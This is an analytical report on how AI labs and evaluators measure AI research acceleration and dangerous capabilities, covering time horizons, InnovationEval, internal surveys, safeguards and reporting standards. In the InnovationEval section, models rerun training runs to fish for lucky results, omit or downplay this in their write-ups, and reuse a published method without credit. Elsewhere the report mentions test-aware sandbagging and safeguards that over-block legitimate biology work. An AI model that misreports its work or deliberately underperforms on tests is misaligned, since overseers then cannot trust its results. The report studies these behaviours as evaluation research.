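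METR's "expenditure horizon", introduced in July 2026, makes a similar comparison in money. It is the budget, including computing power for experiments, at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

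Each agent could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas people would achieve an estimated 4% or so with the same budget. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were noise. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best agents were worth using only for small improvements.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR is best known for estimating models' time horizons. On its original tasks, the horizon doubled about every four months. By early 2026, the leading models could solve some of the hardest tasks in that set. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four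 months.

On 20 November METR published new results for public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present these results as evidence about the acceleration of AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. METR rated difficulty by how long people took to complete the tasks, but the lengths of the added long tasks are estimates.

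Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tests fill a gap, because a model that can't design a useful experiment can't run a research programme alone. But they are harder to interpret. Human graders may disagree about what is useful, and a score of zero doesn't show whether the best design was nearly good enough or hopeless. METR may therefore see no improvement until a model produces its first useful design. The coding tests have the opposite problem, because the best models complete nearly all the tasks.

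The human completion times are another source of error. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so an estimate of four months would stay between about 3.6 and 4.4 months.

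The horizons were less stable. Including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or 28 hours.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number barely affects the trend, because it shifts the line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR timed its hardest tasks with its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the models' progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

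### Research without a known answer

A more demanding test gives a model a research question whose answer isn't public. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two unpublished questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on the two case studies, argues that existing benchmarks are limited to narrow tasks with easily verified answers. The original researchers were well placed to spot a bad result, though they might have favoured their own approach.

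Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a score instead of an expert's verdict. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. Epoch gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. It then compared their results with those of SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

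On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean, although nothing has improved. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out. Epoch's researchers had to check the work themselves, which reduces the value of an automated researcher.

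Epoch then tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so coming up with the idea isn't the only difficulty.

InnovationEval covers a single innovation so far, and its human comparison is a project that had already succeeded. Most human projects are less successful, and the NanoGPT contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. A fairer baseline would be several human teams starting on the same problem with the same computing budget, but that would cost far more than testing the models.

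### Records of work inside companies

Companies can also study what their models do in real projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The success rate also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

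Fitting a logistic curve through the midpoints of the two length ranges gives a rough estimate of the time horizons these rates imply. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. It lies well outside the measured range, so its exact values mean little, but the contrast with the 50% horizon supports Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

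OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. The effect could be large. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of work, with constant success rates of 79% and 25%. If the easier kind grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the model. Researchers may also delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would lower the measured success rate.

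Usage figures are weaker evidence of ability. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. This shows that researchers find the agents worth running, but a company can spend more on agents without getting more research from them.

### Asking the staff

Staff surveys are cheap to run and cover work that no benchmark includes, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

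OpenAI instead asked what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, the first answer implies that researchers think agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7 (1/0.6). The second implies a multiplier of about 1.4, if output is proportional to computing power. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest much smaller gains than the Slack polls.

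Researchers used to check such impressions by timing developers with and without AI. METR (2026) found this increasingly difficult. Some developers held back work they expected AI to speed up, which biases the measured benefit downwards. Many also run several agents in parallel, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much they get done. At OpenAI, two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once during peak use.

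### How the findings fit together

Another way to measure AI's contribution is to look at how fast a company's models improve. METR drew on internal data and about 15 staff interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

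This looks inconsistent with Epoch's results, but the studies measured different things.

| Evidence | Work the AI did | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, time horizons | Separate tasks with human completion times | Task completed | Horizon doubles about every 4 months |
| OpenAI, internal records | Parts of real projects, chosen by researchers | Task completed without human help | 46% at two to four hours |
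| Epoch AI, InnovationEval | A whole research project | Share of a published method's gain | 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol), no improvement (Fable 5) |
| METR, Anthropic assessment | Research by people and AI together | Rise in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier pace |

A 46% success rate is useful if a person checks each result and repairs the failures, but an agent working alone has to complete the whole project. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, each depending on the one before it, an agent with a 46% chance at each would finish about one project in 2,400. The real odds should be better, because agents can sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. Still, a model can save researchers a great deal of time and almost never complete a project on its own.

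Large gains for individuals can produce only a modest gain for the company. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.85 times. The parts that AI doesn't accelerate, such as waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next, soon account for most of the time.

The benchmarks may also overstate the models' abilities. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers to problems and companies can train models on them directly. Progress in research judgement may be slower. METR adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more remarkable than it is.

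### What companies accept as evidence

Anthropic's threshold comes closest to something METR measured. One of its two conditions is that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's safety reports gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, so an assessment based only on public models would have missed some of the acceleration.

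The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, which METR put at about 80% of the total. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a pace of about 1.7 times the earlier one, which is below the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 for the ends of the confidence interval. The 80% estimate is very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Another reader could accept the same numbers and disagree, depending on how likely a doubling must be to count as "plausible".

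Outsiders can't resolve the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and that he promised a company report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

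OpenAI's "High" threshold compares a model's help with that of a very good mid-career engineer, relative to how researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI asked researchers nearly this question in a November survey, and 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, as Infobae reports. This is strong evidence of the researchers' preferences but weaker evidence of their output. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires fully automated research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so OpenAI could confirm it only after months of very fast progress.

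OpenAI also asked researchers where their central ideas came from. Those who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra said all of theirs came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Whether that counts as the model's contribution is a matter of opinion.

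Google's thresholds concern a substantial acceleration over historical rates and the full automation of a team's work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The code figure is good evidence against full automation. The steady index is weaker evidence that AI contributes little, because progress might have slowed without AI. For example, if the index had historically risen by 10 points a year and still did, but would now rise by only 6 without AI, AI would account for 40% of the gain.

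## Combining the evidence: cost, timing and the decision

Developers can't run every kind of test on every model before release. The Frontier Model Forum says they usually start with the cheapest assessment and move to a more expensive one if the question is still open.

### The usual order and its exceptions

A relative capability assessment comes first and is usually enough for a model that trails the frontier. If the comparison isn't reassuring, the developer uses a bottleneck assessment to look for a missing skill. If experts can't identify any remaining bottleneck, a threat simulation can help estimate the added risk and check whether the planned safeguards would be adequate.

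According to the Forum, developers may in practice run different assessments in parallel or alternate between them. They may also run a trial with human participants when no release depends on it, to check that they have chosen the right bottlenecks. A developer whose model gets past every known bottleneck may add safeguards and skip the simulation.

Most misuse testing can wait until shortly before release. But a sophisticated attacker might steal the model's weights during training, so developers need to test earlier for capabilities that would be especially dangerous if such an attacker had them.

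If early signs suggest little risk, developers may begin a limited release while testing continues. They might give access only to red-teamers and trusted partners, or cap how much each user can ask. They can then change or withdraw the model if a test raises concerns. The Forum notes that this mainly helps with risks that grow gradually. An attacker who needs the model only briefly may finish before the developer reacts.

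### Choosing which models to assess

Companies with several research groups may train many models that don't need a full assessment. Some companies exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Specialised models below that threshold, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, may still need closer assessment.

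A fixed compute limit becomes too lenient as algorithms improve. If a new method needs half as much compute for the same result, a model trained with 60% of the limit will be as capable as one trained the old way with 120%. The Forum therefore suggests also considering planned changes to the algorithms, the types of input the model will handle and whether it will be a flagship product.

During training, developers can track leading indicators such as quick benchmark scores or perplexity. A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to start fuller tests immediately. If those tests confirm a dangerous capability, the developer can tighten security for the rest of training and restrict internal access. An unexpectedly low score may also need investigation.

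Partial credit can make these indicators more sensitive because it records progress that a pass-or-fail score misses, such as a model going from completing two steps of a ten-step task to completing seven. But the Forum says nobody can yet reliably predict real-world capabilities from benchmark gains, so steady indicators are only weak evidence about the finished model.

### Time and cost

Relative assessments take days and bottleneck assessments up to a couple of weeks, but the Forum gives no typical duration for threat simulations, which it calls "extremely resource intensive". Active Site's biology trial took more than a year.

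Developers rarely have enough time before a release for a laboratory trial with novices. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had time for benchmarks, multi-step tasks and questioning by virologists, but not for such a trial.

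The table compares the methods, using costs from tests described in earlier sections. The cyber-range figures also appear in Engadget's report on Zero Energy. A "clear" result is one that raises no alarm.

| Method | Time and cost | What a clear result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute screen and leading indicators | Before or during training; little extra cost | The model can skip fuller assessment or follow the normal timetable | Better algorithms or specialised training can make a small model dangerous |
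| Relative capability assessment | Days; about $10,000 to run Fable 5 through ten evaluations | The model is no more capable than one already assessed | Saturated benchmarks hide gains, and old tests miss new abilities |
| Bottleneck assessment | Days to a couple of weeks; $0.4 million to build the Virology Capabilities Test | The model lacks a skill that attackers need | Experts may have chosen the wrong skill |
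| Threat simulation with human participants | More than a year; $1.9 million for Active Site's trial | The model doesn't greatly help people like the participants | Small trials miss real effects, and results go out of date |
| Threat simulation on a cyber range | Five months to build Zero Energy; $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run | The model can't complete that attack alone with that set-up | Real networks differ, and a person might help a model that gets stuck |

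The cost per model of a reusable test falls each time developers use it on another model. Building the Virology Capabilities Test costs $20,000 per model when spread over 20 models. Trials, by contrast, need new participants every time. But the longer developers reuse a test's questions, the more likely models are to saturate them or to have been trained on the answers.

### How much a result should change the estimate

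An expensive test isn't always stronger evidence than a cheap one. Tests can miss dangerous models or flag safe ones, and a test that rarely makes one of these errors may often make the other. Bayes' rule combines the error rates with the developer's estimate before the test:

*P*(dangerous | result) = *P*(result | dangerous) × *P*(dangerous) / *P*(result)

The vertical bar means "given", and "dangerous" here means above a capability threshold.

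In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 models are dangerous, so the chance that a given model is dangerous is 20% before testing. A benchmark screen misses 20% of the dangerous models and flags 30% of the safe ones. A small trial with human participants misses 40% of the dangerous models but flags only 5% of the safe ones.

These rates are invented, but we have reasons to expect a similar pattern in practice. A model can answer written questions well without being much use in a laboratory, so screening with such questions produces many false alarms. A small trial often misses real uplift, but it rarely finds a statistically significant benefit when the model provides none.

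| | Benchmark screen | Small trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged (out of 20) | 16 | 12 |
| Safe models flagged (out of 80) | 24 | 4 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 40% | 75% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 7% | 10% |

The trial is much better than the screen at confirming danger but slightly worse at ruling it out. It clears 84 models, 8 of them dangerous, while the screen clears 60, 4 of them dangerous. A larger trial could miss fewer dangerous models. If it missed only 10% of them, about 3% of the models it cleared would be dangerous.

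This matters because developers often run an expensive test after a cheap one has failed to reassure them. If the two tests' errors are independent, a model that the screen flags and the small trial then clears has a 22% chance of being dangerous, slightly higher than before any testing. A small trial that finds no danger therefore isn't enough reason to dismiss the screen's result.

The risk that remains after a clear result also depends on the starting estimate. After a large jump in capability, a developer might think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A clear result would lower this to 22% after the screen or 30% after the trial. Results that were reassuring for an earlier model may therefore not be reassuring for its successor.

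### When tests fail together

If the screen and the trial make independent errors, together they miss 8% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.4). The chance that a model cleared by both is dangerous then falls to about 3%.

But both tests may fail for the same reason, such as poor prompts, missing tools or a model that refuses to help. If poor elicitation causes both tests to miss the same 15% of dangerous models, and their remaining errors are independent, the screen still misses 20% overall and the trial 40%. But both tests now miss about 16% of dangerous models, twice the 8% they would miss if all their errors were independent. A model that both tests clear has a 6% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 7% after the screen alone. More tests with the same elicitation problem could never reduce that chance below about 3.6%, even if they were otherwise perfect.

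Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 may have had a shared weakness of this kind. Anthropic took several results from an earlier version without harmlessness safeguards, because refusals tended to lower scores in red teaming and in automated tests for known weapons. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. Still, if an expert and an automated test both found that version weak at something, the two findings would not be fully independent. Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final version, which provides some check.

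Evidence from several tests is more useful when the tests would fail for different reasons, so a second team with its own prompts and tools adds more than another benchmark run with the first team's set-up. But a model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms could affect both teams' results.

### The cumulative evidence rule

The Frontier Model Forum advises combining several tests, based on the idea of "cumulative evaluation evidence", but does not know which combination is enough. In February 2026, nine months after giving this advice for biology, the Forum repeated it almost word for word for cyber thresholds, so the question was still open.

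The rule stops a developer from relying on a single saturated or faulty benchmark. But it doesn't specify how much weight each result should get or what to do when results conflict, so two companies with identical results could follow it and reach opposite conclusions. Combining results that share an error also doesn't make the evidence much stronger.

GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber results required this kind of judgment. In a test using flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the model ran an attacker's code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Irregular found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but that it failed all 15 of the hardest challenges and couldn't break into any fully protected target.

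*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI concluded the model met its "Critical" cyber threshold. The threshold's definition refers to hardened systems, so Irregular's failed attacks are evidence against that conclusion. OpenAI evidently found the other evidence more persuasive.

Anthropic, by contrast, judged Mythos 5.2 to be below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work of teams using the model without its help, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wanted to know what scores would have changed it.

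### Safeguards without a firm finding

Companies have often added safeguards when the evidence was inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic applied these protections to Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them. The protections included classifiers that blocked dangerous weapons-related content in real time and security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

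Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for stronger protection. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" but wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

Epoch AI questioned whether Anthropic's evaluations supported the decision. But a precautionary decision needs less evidence than a finding of danger. Test results that don't prove a model would help a novice build a weapon may still be strong enough that its developer can't confidently rule it out.

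Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. More capable models arrived before this was settled, and Anthropic was still taking the same precaution with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT Agent's biology and chemistry capabilities in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026. Outside the Forum, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it assessed were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, and said firmer claims would require detailed threat modelling.

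In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol met the "Critical" threshold for cyber and the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, rather than saying only that it couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities. It also found that Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on risky cyber requests and built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

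Anthropic offers the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.2 to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has focused less on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall risk, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, which summarises part of the Mythos Preview safety report.

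These precautions also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to prevent false alarms, while still restricting fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before, but the number of blocks alone can't show this. OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work.

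### The value of further testing

A test is useful for a release decision only if its result could change that decision. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards would. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2% (1/50).

In the earlier example, a clear result left a 7% chance that the model was dangerous after the screen and a 10% chance after the small trial. The developer should therefore add safeguards whatever the result of either test. A trial could justify leaving them out only if it missed fewer than about 8% of dangerous models, assuming it still flagged 5% of safe ones. If the harm were only 12 times the cost of safeguards, the cut-off would be 8.3%, so a clear result from the cheap screen would justify leaving them out, but one from the more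 expensive trial would not.

Once safeguards are in place, developers have less reason to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold that triggered them. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing that question when it already has the necessary safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, but it leaves less evidence for outsiders and for anyone who later wants to know whether the safeguards were necessary.

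Further tests can still show whether a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biology evaluations for the "High" and "Critical" thresholds. If OpenAI already treats a model as "High", it has little reason to repeat the "High" evaluations, but the "Critical" ones could change which safeguards the model needs.

Testing safeguards can also affect a release. SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biology classifiers turned off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of evading DNA-order screening. After receiving this result, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout. But a classifier can fail, so refusals by the model itself provide a second layer of protection.

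Better capability tests could also let developers relax safeguards that block useful research. The more legitimate work those safeguards prevent, the more a developer can justify spending on a test that might show they are unnecessary.

### Who tests and who decides

Some developers keep assessors separate from the team that builds the model and also have internal reviewers check the assessors' methods and challenge their conclusions, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The separation can't be complete, because assessors need the builders' help with elicitation.

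Developers may also separate the assessors from the people who decide what to do with the results. This lets technical staff report a dangerous capability without being directly responsible for delaying a product. The Forum says decision-makers typically have the authority to stop a release or a training run, and formally accept responsibility for the remaining risk. Naming them ensures that someone is accountable when several teams contribute to a decision.

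This arrangement protects the assessors from commercial pressure better than it protects the decision-makers, who still have to balance safety against the company's other priorities and may have strong reasons to release a model on time. Outside review can provide a further check.

Some developers preregister their scoring rules and planned analysis as well as their methods, which makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation after seeing the results. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on the OpenAI biology test depended on how refusals were counted. A company that chose its scoring rule afterwards could have used the lower score and reported that the model was below the threshold.

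The Forum's reservation about flaws that emerge during testing is reasonable. If a grader rejects correct answers, following the original plan would produce a misleading score.

However, testers can still change a preregistered plan. They can record what they changed, when and why, and report the results under both the original and revised plans where possible. The Active Site researchers, for example, disclosed which analysis they had added afterwards, so readers could give it less weight.

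Developers could also preregister the decision itself, by stating which results would lead them to add safeguards, test further or delay a release. This would answer thezvi's complaint about the missing trigger for Mythos 5.2. Developers would still need room to respond to unexpected evidence, but a written plan would make any departure from it visible.

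## How closely company practice matches and what outsiders can check

The Frontier Model Forum's members agree more on which capabilities worry them than on how to test for them. In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Forum listed nine public cyber benchmarks that members had cited in their model reports. Seven appear in only one company's reports. The other two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each appear in three companies' reports.

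| Member | Public cyber benchmarks cited |
|---|---|
| Amazon | CTIBench, Cybench, CyberMetric, SECURE |
| Anthropic | Cybench, CyberGym, SWE-bench Verified |
| Google DeepMind | SWE-bench Verified |
| Meta | Cybench, CyberSecEval 4 |
| Microsoft | SecBench |
| OpenAI | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified |

Nine of the 15 possible pairs among the six members have no benchmark in common, and Microsoft shares none with any other member. The Forum says the list is not comprehensive, and companies also run private tests, so the true overlap may be larger. But the benchmarks also measure different abilities. CyberMetric and SecBench consist mainly of questions about security, Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary software repair.

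By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had more tests in common. Both were using ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which ask a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench because it was saturated. ExploitBench was already saturated too, with GPT-6 Astra getting full marks on its 41 flaws even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspects contamination. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

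Other companies' models may have learned about the same flaws, so their scores could be inflated too. OpenAI also built an internal version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. This version is a better test of skill, but other companies can't report scores on it unless OpenAI shares it.

### Biology reports side by side

The members' thresholds are most alike in biology, but their published evidence still differs. The table compares reports from three members. The Google entry comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) and concerns a report from June 2025, so Google may publish more now.

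| Report | Biology tests | Points of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Four on laboratory know-how, four on biological design | Experts' scores for know-how; mainly experts' opinions for design |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Five kinds of automated test, plus expert ratings | Average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT); 57 specialists on a sequence-design exercise |
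| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Six benchmark scores | Earlier Gemini models; no human scores |

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the VCT but with different cutoff scores. Anthropic uses the average expert's score, 22.1%, while OpenAI uses roughly the 80th percentile of the 36 experts who took the test, 31%. A model that scored 27% would exceed Anthropic's cutoff but not OpenAI's. Leading models now score above 50%, so this difference no longer affects decisions about them.

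For more advanced capabilities, the choice of bar still matters. OpenAI set the bars for three of its four design tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. Anthropic measured how well people did on its sequence-design exercise. Measured scores are firmer evidence than opinions about what score would be worrying, but they don't show how well a model must do to be dangerous.

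Companies' scores are hard to compare even on the same test. OpenAI reports 55.8% for Astra on the VCT, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio, which leaves out refused questions, got 57.8% in its own run of a pre-release version. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. Astra is slightly behind Mythos 5.1, level with it or ahead, depending on the scoring rule.

A single outside tester can apply the same rule to every company, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. In an earlier pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that when it excluded refusals, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 outscored the model under test on two of its benchmarks. But those two models refused 35% to 90% of the questions. If a model refuses 90% of a 200-question test and gets 60% of the rest right, its score is based on only 20 questions and has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

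The detail given about elicitation varies within a single report. For one of its design tests, OpenAI says that Astra received 5,000 labelled examples, a programming environment and web search. For the capability tests as a whole, it says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". A reader can't tell from this how hard OpenAI worked to raise Astra's score on a particular laboratory test.

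The companies also use outside testers differently. OpenAI's report on Astra includes results from SecureBio on biology and Irregular on cyber. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house, though it says outside evaluators' findings contributed to its risk decisions. The results of METR's external testing were consistent with Anthropic's assessment that the risk from automated AI research was low.

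Companies also differ in which risks they cover. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk domains, alongside CBRN, cyber and machine-learning research. OpenAI's framework has no category for manipulation. Anthropic tests for it, but classed the Mythos 5.1 result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

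A company's coverage can also change from one model to the next. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight developers in November 2025. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic prioritised biological risks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no internal or external chemical evaluations. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported ratings from three chemistry experts.

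Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute outside the Forum, follows some of the same practices. It measures models against risk thresholds and treats a failure to rule out danger as a reason for caution. Like the Forum, it considers detailed threat modelling necessary for firm conclusions.

### Reporting tiers and the STREAM standard

Outsiders can judge a company's tests only if they know how it ran them. In March 2025, the Forum proposed three levels of disclosure in biology. That August, a group from research organisations including GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford published a more detailed standard for what a public report should contain.

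McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups:

- how the test relates to a specific threat
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they elicited the model's ability
- how the model performed, including the uncertainty
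- how people or another baseline performed
- how the company interpreted the results

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no test has to meet all 28.

The most demanding criteria concern what a result would prove. In one of the standard's sample answers, a developer states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because science undergraduates reach that score on the test. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to further testing. Because the developer states this rule in advance, readers can check whether it was followed.

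Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria the reports at least partly met.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
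| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

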